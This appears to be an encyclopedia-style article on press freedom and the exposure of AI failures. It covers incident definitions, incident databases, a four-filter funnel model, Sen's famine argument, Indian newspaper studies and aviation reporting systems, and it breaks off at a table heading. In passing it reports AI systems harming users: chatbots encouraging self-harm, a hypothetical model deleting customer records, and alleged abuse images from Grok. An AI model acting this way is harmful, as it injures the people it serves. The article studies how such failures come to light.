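# Press Freedom and the Exposure of AI Failures

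## How an AI failure becomes publicly known

Press freedom is the legal and practical ability of reporters to gather and publish information without state control or reprisal. It matters to the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems often fail out of public view, such as in a private conversation with a chatbot, a lender's scoring model, or a company's test environment. The public learns of such a failure only if someone notices it and someone publishes it. Journalists, companies, courts, regulators and outside researchers all do some of that work, and people disagree about how much of it a society can safely leave to each.

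### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The usual vocabulary for AI failures comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that count: injury to health, including psychological injury; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of rights or of the laws protecting them; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database's *About* page gives the example of a facial recognition system that causes the arrest of an innocent person.

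An AI hazard is an event or condition involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. In December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gave this label to a warning from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks and insurers. The authority had told firms to prepare for the possibility that advances in AI would expose weaknesses in their cryptography, but no breach had occurred.

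A near miss is a failure that would have caused harm if someone hadn't caught it or if luck hadn't prevented it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a robot that behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. They would usually leave out a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because its built-in safeguard worked.

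Record-keepers disagree about how to classify near misses. Perset and Aranda class them as hazards, while the editors of the AI Incident Database count them as incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the editors' rule with Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights. The difference matters because a near miss leaves no injured person to sue or call a newspaper, and often the only people who know of it work for the company whose system failed.

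### Six routes to the public

A failure can reach the public in several ways.

1. The company discloses it. In October 2025 OpenAI published figures on how often its models gave "undesired" responses in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with an estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No outsider could have worked these out.
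2. The company reports it to a regulator, and the report later becomes public. Vehicle crash filings work this way in the United States. Publication does not follow automatically, though: Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that the authorities who receive incident reports under the EU AI Act have no mandate to share them with the public.
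3. Someone sues. In a case that the OECD monitor recorded on 1 December 2026, New Mexico's justice department alleged that the chatbot Grok had generated sexual abuse images of children, and that Elon Musk's companies had ignored repeated warnings. A complaint like this puts claims about a company's internal conduct on the public record before any court has tested them.
4. An insider blows the whistle or leaks a document. Fear holds many back. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of workshop slides, proposes a reporting channel that strips out identities so that engineers can describe failures without risking reprisal.
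5. An outside researcher finds it, usually by testing the system. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, three of the twelve matching entries were reports of safety tests.
6. A journalist goes looking. A reporter might collect refusal letters from loan applicants, say, and notice that the same few postcodes keep turning up.

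AI failures rarely become public through only one of these routes. Suppose an engineer leaks a screenshot of an internal chat about a model that deleted customer records. The screenshot alone is weak evidence, and Atherton and McGregor tell their editors to avoid screenshots whose origin nobody can trace. A newsroom can establish who wrote the messages, find a second source, put the allegation to the company and keep the engineer's name confidential. A researcher's finding often needs similar help. A paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack enters the AI Incident Database only as an "issue", the editors' word for a harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. It needs an actual event to become an incident, and finding the person affected is ordinary reporting work.

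Regulators can also add to what reporters find. In an example from the same guide, a local news report describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, and a regulator then issues a notice of investigation. The regulator can demand vehicle logs that reporters will not see. Atherton and McGregor write that an institution's own documents can be authoritative about what it did but "self-protective about responsibility", while journalism is more independent but may rely on partial access or anonymous sources. They think the strongest records often combine the two.

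This makes it harder to say what share of AI failures the press exposed. A newspaper does very different amounts of work when it discovers a failure, confirms a leak or summarises a court filing, but each results in an article. Anyone who counts articles will therefore credit the press equally for all three and overstate its part in discovery.

Checking also takes money and skill, which legal freedom does not provide. A country can protect reporters from censors and police and still have no newsroom able to spend six months on a credit model or to tell whether a company's technical explanation makes sense. Another country may have capable reporters with a sound story who would go to prison for printing it. The failure goes unreported in both cases, but the remedies have little in common, because repealing a censorship law does not help a newspaper that has laid off its investigative desk.

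### Where the record is kept

Three public collections hold most of what researchers know about AI incidents. The AI Incident Database is an archive run by a non-profit. Volunteers and staff submit news articles, court filings and other public documents, and human editors group them by event. Atherton (2026) reported that its numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July. The OECD's monitor is an automated system that gathers news stories from around the world and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. It listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The AIAAIC Repository (short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent public-interest collection. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for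 Trustworthy AI*.

The totals measure different things. The OECD's figure includes forecasts and announcements as well as injuries; one of its hazards for 1 December is a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put an AI data centre into orbit. Each collection, however, depends heavily on published reports. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* tells readers to treat the database's contents as representative of "public incidents", not of everything known within the industry. A researcher who finds that nearly every entry cites a news story therefore cannot conclude that the press uncovers nearly every failure, because most failures that no one reported could not have been included.

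### Four filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a database as a funnel with six stages, which fold without much loss into four.

The first step is detection, in which somebody notices the harm. The second is attribution, in which that person recognises an AI system as part of the cause. A family refused a loan knows about the refusal but may not know that a model produced it. The third is disclosure, which requires a record of the event to survive and reach someone willing to report it. The last is capture, in which a database picks up the report and its editors or software judge that it fits their definition. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the OECD's software analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keeps between 10 and 30 of them (the page gives both figures).

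An event has to pass all four filters, so the pass rates multiply. The example below compares two kinds of failure that resemble the ones Mengesha and colleagues contrast. In one, a popular English-language chatbot gives a user a shocking and harmful answer, the user posts it, and it spreads. In the other, a credit-scoring model lowers the scores of everyone in certain postcodes without any obvious sign. The example starts with 1,000 harmful events of each kind. Its pass rates are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

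| Filter | Chatbot: pass rate | Chatbot: events left | Scoring error: pass rate | Scoring error: events left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Detection | 0.8 | 800 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Attribution to AI | 0.9 | 720 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | 360 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Capture | 0.5 | 180 | 0.5 | 2 |

For the chatbot, 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.18, so 180 of the 1,000 events end up in the database. For the scoring model, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.002, so only two do. Someone reading the database would think chatbot failures were 90 times as common, although the example assumes the two are equally frequent. This gap builds up over the first three stages, each of which contributes a factor of five or less, while the capture rate is the same for both systems.

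The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of what different remedies can do. If a law forced lenders to disclose publicly every scoring error they knew about, disclosure would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the database would receive 20 events instead of two. The law would not help with another 960 events, because nobody noticed the harm or traced it to the model. If, without the law, reporters and researchers became good enough at spotting scoring errors to raise detection and attribution to the chatbot's levels, the database would receive 36 events. With both remedies, it would receive 360, far more than the two gains added together. The numbers are only illustrative, but whenever two remedies work on different filters, each makes the other more valuable.

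The funnel simplifies this process. Publicity also helps people detect later failures, since the first widely reported wrongful arrest involving facial recognition gives every later defendant's lawyer a reason to ask whether the police used it. A law can affect both detection and disclosure if it requires companies to look for failures as well as report them. A confidential report to a regulator discloses a failure to the state but not to the public.

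Still, at least one real estimate implies much greater losses than the invented example. Working mostly from OpenAI's published figures, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 4 million US chatbot conversations in 2025 encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The estimate is loose because they had to assume that other companies' chatbots behaved much like OpenAI's. Their search of the AI Incident Database for that year found the twelve entries mentioned above, a few of which each covered many cases. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, almost none of these conversations left a separate public trace, and the best evidence that they happened came from OpenAI.

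### Three views of who should do the work

Some people argue that a free press is the main safeguard, because reporters need no one's permission to start asking questions and because those in power deal with a failure faster once it has embarrassed them in front of voters or customers. The idea is older than AI, and its best-known evidence comes from research on famine.

Others would rely mainly on reporting duties, which are legal obligations on companies to tell an authority or the public about incidents. They point to aviation and similar industries, where incidents are reported whether or not they are newsworthy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, and its design questions include how to collect near misses, the events least likely to make the news. Sean McGregor, who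 launched the AI Incident Database, makes the commercial argument in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good safety statistics collected by governments, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm done by the least responsible one.

Another view is that a state can learn of failures without a free press. Inspectors can enter a company's offices, officials can order confidential reports, and ministries can read citizens' complaints. On this view, safety requires informing the people with the power to fix a problem, but not the public.

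These views make different predictions about who finds a failure that a company has reason to hide and no victim has noticed. They also differ on whether a company changes its conduct once a regulator knows or only once its customers do, and on whether officials in a censored system pass bad news upward or hide it to protect themselves. Governments' own systems can fail too. Paeth and colleagues recount the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many of the families' children went into foster care, and the scandal brought down the government. Under a duty to report such a failure, one part of the state would report to another, and whether the public heard of it would depend on what reporters were free and able to find out.

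## The case for a free press: famines, floods and accountable governments

The best-known argument that a free press prevents disasters comes from Amartya Sen, the Indian economist who won the Nobel Prize in 1998. He observed that no substantial famine had ever struck an independent democracy with a relatively free press. In *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen (1999) reviewed the famines of the Soviet Union in the 1930s, China from 1958 to 1961, Ireland and India under foreign rule, and Ethiopia and Somalia under dictators, and found no exceptions.

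Part of the explanation is that famines are cheap to stop. They kill the poorest people, who starve because they have lost the income to buy food, and a government can restore that income by hiring them for public works. The blogger Daniel Davies (2005) estimates the cost in *Sen on famines and democracy*. Even a very bad famine rarely kills a tenth of a population. The poorest tenth often consume only about 3% of national income, and they starve when their consumption drops below subsistence, even if it doesn't drop to nothing, so making up the difference might take 1.5% of national income. Almost any government that controls its territory can find that much, but not all of them try.

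### Informing a government and putting pressure on it

Newspapers can bring about relief in two ways. They can inform a government that wants to help but doesn't know how bad things are. They can also put pressure on a government that knows but would rather do nothing, by giving voters a reason to punish inaction at the next election. Inspectors and confidential reports can't fully replace the press, because they can inform a government without embarrassing it in public.

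China's famine is the standard example of missing information. It followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to collectivise farming and rapidly industrialise the countryside, and killed an estimated 15 to 30 million people. Local officials who wanted promotion exaggerated their harvests and handed over grain that their villages needed, and no independent reporter could investigate. According to *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003), neither the Chinese public nor the political elite knew of the famine. Mao himself later conceded, "Without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

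Ignorance can't fully explain the famine, though, because China's defence minister did tell Mao the truth, as a reader replying to Davies pointed out. Sen emphasises the lack of any challenge to the policies, which continued for three years because China had no opposition in parliament, no free press and no contested elections. Ignorance and the lack of challenge also reinforce each other. Officials falsify reports when they expect their superiors to punish bad news, and leaders who face no public criticism have little reason to stop punishing it. Davies describes something similar in Malawi, where leaders of the women's movement headed off at least one famine by telling the government about it when nobody else felt able to.

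The Bengal famine of 1943 was closer to a pure case of too little pressure on the government to act. About three million people died in the province, then part of British India, during the war with Japan. The British administration's Famine Codes, which dated from the 1880s, listed the warning signs of famine and the relief that officials had to provide. Sen (1987), in *Food and Freedom*, reports that the government never declared a famine. The governor of Bengal admitted in an internal message, Sen reports, that a declaration would have obliged the government to act. Ó Gráda's history of the famine, *'Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency'*, also gives a less cynical reason, that the province did not have enough food to supply the rations the Codes prescribed.

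Wartime authorities censored the Bengali press but did not ban reports of the famine. Ó Gráda describes how censors withheld the scale of a devastating wave that hit the coast in October 1942, because the details might have helped the Japanese, and how the authorities censored or closed nationalist newspapers. *The Statesman*, Calcutta's most influential English-language daily, spent months repeating the official line that Bengal had enough rice and that hoarders were to blame. It began to turn against that line in July 1943, and in August it printed photographs of the starving that made headlines around the world. By then the viceroy in Delhi was pleading with London for food. The war cabinet decided on 31 July that hoarding was the problem and offered only token shipments. On 24 September it refused to divert ships to carry grain before the next Indian harvest.

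So the people with the power to help knew about the famine from at least July. Starving Bengalis could not vote out the ministers who had turned the viceroy down. Those ministers answered to voters in Britain, and *The Statesman* complained in October that censorship had until recently kept those voters from learning of any famine.

H. S. Suhrawardy, Bengal's minister for food supplies, defended official silence by saying that talk of shortage would only cause panic and more hoarding. He had some evidence for this. In February a minister in the previous government had published an estimate that the province would produce 6.9 million tons of rice and needed 9.3 million, and the price of rice had jumped. Journalists also raise false alarms. Davies recalls that Senegal once had to return aid after local media convinced the government that a famine was coming. But reassurance did not keep food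 affordable in Bengal. Myhrvold-Hanssen puts grain prices in 1942–43 at almost four times their level of three years earlier. Nobody could press ministers to deal with the shortage while they were denying it.

After independence in 1947, India kept the system that the Famine Codes had created, and famines on Bengal's scale stopped. India had less food per person than in the late nineteenth century, when it suffered several famines, so Sen doesn't credit better harvests. He compares the Indian state of Maharashtra with the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, in 1973. Drought had left Maharashtra producing about a third as much cereal per person as the Sahel, and the total supply available to each person was little more than half as large, but only the Sahel had a famine. Sen thinks opposition parties and newspapers supplied the "political triggering mechanism" that the Codes had lacked.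 The rules were much the same as in 1943, but a government that ignored them now expected to suffer politically.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a freer press. India also gained independence, universal suffrage, opposition parties and large public grain stocks at the same time, and any of these changes might have prevented further famines.

### More readers, more relief

In *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, Besley and Burgess (2002) tried to isolate the effect of newspapers by comparing Indian states. They quote an earlier lecture in which Sen credits newspapers with "making the facts known and forcing the challenge to be faced", but their own model covers only the second of these effects.

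In the model, a politician in office is one of three types. Altruists always work hard to help the victims of a disaster, selfish politicians never do, and opportunists do so if it improves their chances of re-election. Voters can't see which type they have. A drought or flood then hits a share β of the poor. The victims may see relief arrive or hear about it from the media, while the rest of the poor can learn of it only from the media. If *p* is the chance that a victim learns of the politician's effort, and *q* the chance that another poor voter does, the share of poor voters who know is

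*s* = β*p* + (1 − β)*q*

Poor voters who know of the effort vote for the incumbent. Gratitude has nothing to do with it. Effort proves that the politician isn't the selfish type, and these voters may need help themselves next time. Poor voters who have heard nothing stay at home, and everyone else votes on ideology. An opportunist therefore adds effort until one more unit costs as much as the extra chance of re-election is worth:

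[γσΩ / 2(*b* − *a*)(1 − γ)] × [β*p*′ + (1 − β)*q*′] = 1

Here γ is the poor's share of the population, σ is their turnout and Ω is the value of staying in office. The term 2(*b* − *a*) is the range of uncertainty about the ideological vote, and *p*′ and *q*′ are the extra knowledge created by one more unit of effort. The 1 on the right is the burden of that unit on the politician. Besley and Burgess assume that effort creates more knowledge where the media reach more people, so wider readership raises *p*′ and *q*′ and leads the politician to make more effort. Higher turnout also increases effort. Neither effect occurs if the politician is certain to win or certain to lose, because effort then brings no gain.

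*Mass Media and Political Accountability* (Besley, Burgess and Prat, 2002) explains the idea with fifty villages, one of which floods. Without newspapers, only the people in that village can judge how the government responded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each village has 1,000 voters, so up to 1,000 votes depend on the relief effort. If a newspaper reaches a fifth of the voters in the other 49 villages, another 9,800 people can judge the response, and up to 10,800 votes depend on it, almost eleven times as many.

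Surprisingly for a theory of accountability, the newspapers in this model report only help that arrived and never expose a failure. A politician who does nothing loses because the newspapers have no help to report.

To test the model, Besley and Burgess gathered figures for India's sixteen main states from 1958 to 1992. They looked at two kinds of shock, falls in grain production and flood damage to crops, and two kinds of response, the grain that each state distributed through its public system and the money it spent on disaster relief. States distributed more grain when production fell and spent more on relief when floods ruined crops, so each shock has its own matching response. In simplified form, their equation is

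response = state effect + year effect + δ × shock + φ × circulation + λ × (shock × circulation) + other factors

The state effect accounts for permanent differences between states, and the year effect accounts for anything that happened to the whole country in a given year. The most important term, λ, measures whether a shock of the same size draws a bigger response in states where people buy more newspapers.

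When food production fell by 10%, an Indian state with median newspaper circulation increased its public food distribution by 1%, while a state at the 75th percentile increased it by 2.28%. Relief spending after floods also rose more in states with higher circulation. The effect came from newspapers in regional languages. Circulation in English and Hindi made no detectable difference, which makes sense if regional papers carry the local news and the rural poor can read them.

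Besley and colleagues also ranked the states by how strongly their food distribution responded to changes in production. A selection of the rankings shows that wealth had little to do with how responsive a state was.

| State | Responsiveness | Newspaper circulation | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Maharashtra | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Assam | 6 | 15 | 10 |
| Punjab | 11 | 5 | 1 |
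| Haryana | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Bihar | 16 | 14 | 16 |

Across all sixteen states, responsiveness has a rank correlation of about 0.75 with newspaper circulation and about 0.26 with income. Assam is an exception, with few newspapers but a fairly responsive government.

A 2.28% rise in public distribution is more than twice a 1% rise, but both are small compared with the loss in production. Based on the averages in Besley and Burgess's data, a 10% fall in production means about 22 kilograms less grain per person, and a 2.28% rise in public distribution replaces less than half a kilogram of it. If all the extra grain went to the poorest tenth, each of them would get about 4.5 kilograms, or roughly ten days of bare rations, which could keep someone alive until the next wage or harvest. The study measures what governments distributed and has no data on deaths.

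Other explanations are also possible. Besley and Burgess adjust for income, urbanisation, population and grants from the central government, but not for literacy, and Kerala's population was far more literate than India's as a whole. The state effects account for a constant gap in literacy, but not one that grew over the period. The regional-language result makes it harder to dismiss newspapers as merely a sign of general development. But if poor people in some states were learning to read in their own language and organising politically at the same time, the data would look much the same even if journalists had no influence.

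Besley and Burgess try to address this problem by using newspaper ownership to predict circulation. Newspapers sold less well in states where political parties owned more of the titles, presumably because readers trusted party-owned papers less. When they use only the differences in circulation that ownership predicts, the estimated effect of newspapers gets larger. The method fails if ownership affects relief other than through circulation, which seems quite possible, since a state whose parties run newspapers may well have unusual politics in other ways.

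The study also doesn't compare a free press with a censored one. All sixteen states were in one country with a relatively free press, and they differed in how many people read newspapers. Nor can the study cleanly separate the effect of informing governments from the effect of putting pressure on them, because a minister might have learned of a drought from the newspaper. But higher turnout and closer political competition also made governments more responsive, which is easier to explain by fear of losing office than by better information.

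Elections do not guarantee a press of this kind. Besley and colleagues found that 36 of the 151 countries that had held elections in the previous five years had one of the two lowest scores on a six-point scale of press freedom. A government can also buy a newspaper's silence with bribes or with regulation that favours the owner. In Besley and colleagues' model, this gets more expensive as the number of outlets grows. If all the other newspapers keep quiet, the remaining one has an exclusive, so the government has to pay each newspaper the full value of an exclusive. If an exclusive is worth £1 million, silencing ten newspapers costs £10 million.

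### What else is on the news

Circulation figures don't show what newspapers reported. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied whether news coverage affected US relief, using data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The American television networks covered about a tenth of these disasters on the evening news, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to 19%.

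Severe disasters attract both news coverage and aid, so a correlation between the two would be weak evidence that coverage increases aid. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used the Olympic Games, which take up airtime on dates that have nothing to do with how badly disaster victims need help. This makes the Games a natural experiment, in which chance or circumstance sorts cases into groups much as a researcher would in a trial. Their other measure was the number of minutes that a typical broadcast gave to its top three stories, which reached sixteen and a half on the day in 1995 when a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder.

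They open with two Indian storms of similar size. One killed 250 people when there was little other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the American ambassador declared a disaster, which released aid. The other killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day a teenager shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. The networks ignored the storm, and its victims got no American relief.

The full data show the same thing. During the Olympics, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to receive relief. It had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as a disaster on an ordinary day. A disaster during the busiest periods for other news had to kill about six times as many people as one during the quietest. For borderline disasters, the ones that made the news only if little else was happening, coverage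 raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, though the margin of error is wide. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters receive help anyway and the smallest rarely do.

Eisensee and Strömberg also tested whether big events might distract officials directly, with little role for television. They dropped the Olympics that had caused political rows and, separately, the busiest third of each year's news. The estimates barely changed, although the second check left too few cases for much precision.

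They do not claim to know why coverage works, but missing information is an unlikely explanation. The American ambassador in the affected country usually declares the disaster, and would hardly need American news coverage to learn of a storm that has killed hundreds of people nearby. Coverage more likely changed how much people in the United States would care. This first decision was also cheap, which probably made it easier to influence. For most of the period, a declaration initially released no more than $25,000. A news story might have less effect on a decision that costs billions.

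Attention given to one disaster is not available for another, and television networks cover some kinds of disaster much more than others. They covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, but fewer than 5% of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. After adjusting for the region and the number of people affected, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage had to kill nearly 39,000 people for every one killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Media Coverage of Disasters*, found a similar pattern in a newer and broader dataset of 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries, where earthquakes, accidents and wildfires drew far more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

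This is a problem for Sen's assumption that famines are dramatic enough to attract reporters. But his argument is about a government's own citizens, and a drought in Maharashtra was front-page news for people who lived there, even though it was a minor foreign story for viewers in Ohio.

### Bihar, everyday hunger and the political contract

Bihar, a poor state in northern India, is the counterexample critics raise most often. Drought struck it in 1966, when India had elections and free newspapers. Myhrvold-Hanssen reports that nine of its seventeen districts produced less than half their normal output. In one survey, average intake fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200, and farm labourers ate far less than farmers who worked their own land. The state registered 34% more deaths per person in 1967 than in 1968. Bihar's newspapers largely accepted the official account, which blamed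 the weather. They could have asked why rice cost three times as much in Bihar as in Punjab. Part of the reason was that the government had banned the grain trade between states.

Sen's defenders can answer that Bihar suffered much less than Bengal. Bihar's death rate in 1967 was about 14 per thousand against a normal rate of about 10, an excess of around 4 per thousand. Bengal lost about three million of its roughly 60 million people, or 50 per thousand. The government also declared a famine in Bihar, in April 1967, whereas the government in Bengal never declared one. This is a fair reply, but it relies on the word "substantial" in Sen's claim, and the claim is hard to refute if its defenders can dismiss awkward cases as too small. Davies makes a similar complaint about the word "democracy", because Sen counted Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe as a functioning democracy.

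A claim about degree seems better than the universal rule. Bihar ranked last of the sixteen states in government responsiveness and fourteenth in newspaper circulation, with about 2 copies a day per 100 people, compared with 15 in Kerala. Besley and Burgess would expect a government to respond badly where the press was legally free but few people could read it.

Everyday hunger is a harder problem than famine. Sen himself estimated that India had 3.8 million excess deaths in 1985, a year without a famine. At that rate, ordinary poverty would kill as many people in India in eight years as the Great Leap famine killed in China, using the high estimate of 29.5 million. By then, life expectancy was 69 in China, where the press was censored, and 56 in India. *Does Democracy Avert Famine?* (Massing, 2003) described about 350 million Indians still going to bed hungry while the government held more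 than 50 million tons of surplus grain.

Sen never claimed that newspapers would end this kind of hunger. A child's death from infection after years of poor food isn't news, because such deaths happen every day. Editors' choices make the neglect worse. Firstpost's *Dr Sen, how can a desperately dependent press be FREE?* quotes a summary of Sen's complaint that class divisions shape what Indian newspapers cover and ignore, and adds that the country's main newspapers depend on the government for substantial revenue. Davies suggests another reason why publicity helps with famine in particular. Everyone knows that the remedy for famine is to move food or money to the people who lack it. Malnutrition and malaria kill more people, but they arise from complicated social arrangements that a government can't fix in a few weeks, however angry the voters are.

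Alex de Waal, a scholar of famine in Africa, argues in *Famine Crimes* (1997) that the press matters less than a political contract between rulers and ruled. In his view, countries escape famine when citizens come to see protection from it as a right, organise to demand it, and bring down governments that fail to provide it. Journalists can report breaches of such a contract but can't create one. Sudan fits his argument well. It had a free press and competitive elections between 1986 and 1989, yet the south suffered a severe famine. Myhrvold-Hanssen notes that southerners had too little representation in the national assembly and that the press largely ignored them.

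De Waal and Sen disagree less than they appear to. *Hunger and Public Action* (Dreze and Sen, 1989) also treats opposition and protest as part of what keeps a government honest, and warns that government relief work deteriorates easily without public vigilance. De Waal is right that publicity achieves little if the people who see it don't think the victims have a claim on them. But a commitment to relief is also weak if nobody can check it. The Famine Codes were a written promise of relief, and the government in Bengal avoided it by declining to declare a famine. Nigeria in 1973 and 1974 is a partial exception to both accounts. Its newspapers helped bring relief to the drought-stricken north under a government that was not very pluralistic, so publicity can sometimes influence rulers who face no election.

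### What carries over to an AI company

Sen's argument applies to a private AI company only if people can see the harm, tell who is to blame, and punish the company or persuade someone else to.

Starvation is hard to hide from people nearby, and a chatbot's harmful answer is also fairly visible. An error in a credit-scoring model is more like India's everyday hunger, because it gradually harms people who don't know that they have anything in common. A near miss is hard to notice because it causes no harm.

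It is simpler to blame governments than companies. Voters expect the state to feed people in a famine whether drought, speculation or war caused it, so they can get angry before the cause is settled. Companies have no such general duty. If a company offers a chatbot under its own name, the public knows whom to hold responsible. But a bank might refuse loans using a scoring model from one supplier, built on a second company's language model and trained on a third company's data, and each of them could plausibly blame the others.

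The ability to punish varies most. Nobody elects an AI company's managers, but customers, investors, courts and regulators can all hurt the company. Evidence about companies is needed to tell whether they do so often enough to change its behaviour. Besley and Burgess's model suggests where to expect trouble. A flooded village gets help because people in the other 49 read about it and have votes. Similarly, a chatbot has many subscribers who have come to no harm but could be next, and who can cancel. Someone whom the police arrest because of a faulty face match has no such power, because the software company's customer is the police force, which may be quite satisfied with the product. A company with no serious competitor also has little to gain from extra effort, like a politician who can't lose.

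Reporters can tell the company itself less than they could have told Mao's government, which lacked facts that a reporter could have found by visiting a village. An AI developer holds its own logs and usually knows more about its product than any journalist, as OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations showed. Its executives may still not know about a problem if their staff are afraid to bring them bad news. Otherwise, outsiders learn the most from a news story, including customers, regulators, and other companies whose systems may have the same fault.

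Even a company that meets all these conditions may feel the pressure only after a failure, when it is too late to prevent it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. A post of the same title on the blog Marginal Revolution (2021) quotes their estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, so governments that follow the votes spend far too little on it. If customers and investors think the same way, a company will gain more from a quick apology and a fix than from months of testing that prevent the failure, since a failure that never happens gives nobody a reason to praise the company.

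Some AI failures also lack an obvious remedy. Shipping grain to a hungry district is difficult, but people have known how to do it for centuries. A company can likewise withdraw a faulty feature within hours of a bad headline. When its engineers don't know how to remove a weakness, however, public anger can at most make the company limit how people use the system or stop selling it.

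## The case for legal duties to report

Press coverage usually puts pressure on a company only after a failure has hurt someone. A legal duty to report can work earlier, because it applies even if no victim has complained and no editor would run the story.

A hospital's triage software might rank patients with a certain heart condition too low. Each patient would know only that the wait was long. The software's supplier might find the error in a routine check, correct it in the next update and have no reason to tell anyone. A reporting duty would require the supplier to tell a regulator, which could then ask every other hospital with the same software to look for patients who had waited too long. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues similarly argue that general-purpose AI should have the kind of adverse event reporting long used in healthcare and transport.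 Many of the technology's risks depend on where and how people use it, so they may appear only after release, however carefully the developer tested it.

Regulators can also receive information that a company could not safely publish. A developer that finds a way round its own safeguards can describe it to an official while engineers are still fixing the problem, whereas a newspaper article would also inform attackers. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. A reporter might get one of these summaries through a leak, but would not get them regularly from every company.

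### Near misses and miles driven

Near misses are useful mainly because they are so common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault in an automated system causes one accident and 100 near misses in an average year, and that a software update doubles the risk. The expected number of accidents rises from one to two. But if accidents happen independently, two or more would occur by chance in about 26% of ordinary years (1 − 2/e), so a year with two accidents is weak evidence of a problem. Near misses would rise from 100 to 200, far outside their normal variation of about 10 either way (the square root of 100). After three months, 50 near misses instead of the usual 25 would already be hard to explain by chance, possibly before any accident had happened.

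Counts of incidents also mean little without a measure of use. If one company's robotaxis have 30 crashes in 10 million miles and another's have six in one million, the first company will get the worse headlines even though its cars crash half as often per mile. The companies hold the mileage figures, and a regulator can order them to disclose them on the same terms.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

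Aviation is the usual model for this kind of reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

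The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, warn airlines and airports about urgent hazards, and put many of the accounts in a public database.

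Pilots have an incentive to report their own mistakes. If a pilot broke a rule inadvertently and reported it within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence, provided that it has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The protection does not extend to crimes or accidents. The FAA gives up very little by offering this protection, since without the reports it would never have heard of most of these mistakes and could not have punished them. Pilots also have an unusually strong interest in air safety because their own lives depend on it.

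A compulsory system operates alongside the confidential one. Operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, and the NTSB publishes the findings of its investigations.

Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, as NASA itself warns, because a rise in reports may only mean that more people are willing to report. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) reviews research that found the same problem in other safety-critical fields, where recorded incident rates depend heavily on reporters' incentives and on whether they have a confidential or non-punitive channel. The near-miss calculation above therefore needs data that doesn't depend on voluntary reporting, which airlines can get from flight data recorders and AI developers can get from their logs.

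The bargain with pilots is harder to offer to an AI company. A regulator can promise not to fine a company that reports its own failures, but it can't promise that customers will stay or that injured people won't sue. It can still penalize concealing a failure more heavily than the failure itself. An engineer at the company is in a position more like a pilot's, and might well tell a neutral body what the company's lawyers would prefer to leave out.

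### The present rules

The table covers the main duties that apply to AI developers and to makers of automated vehicles, including some that have not yet started.

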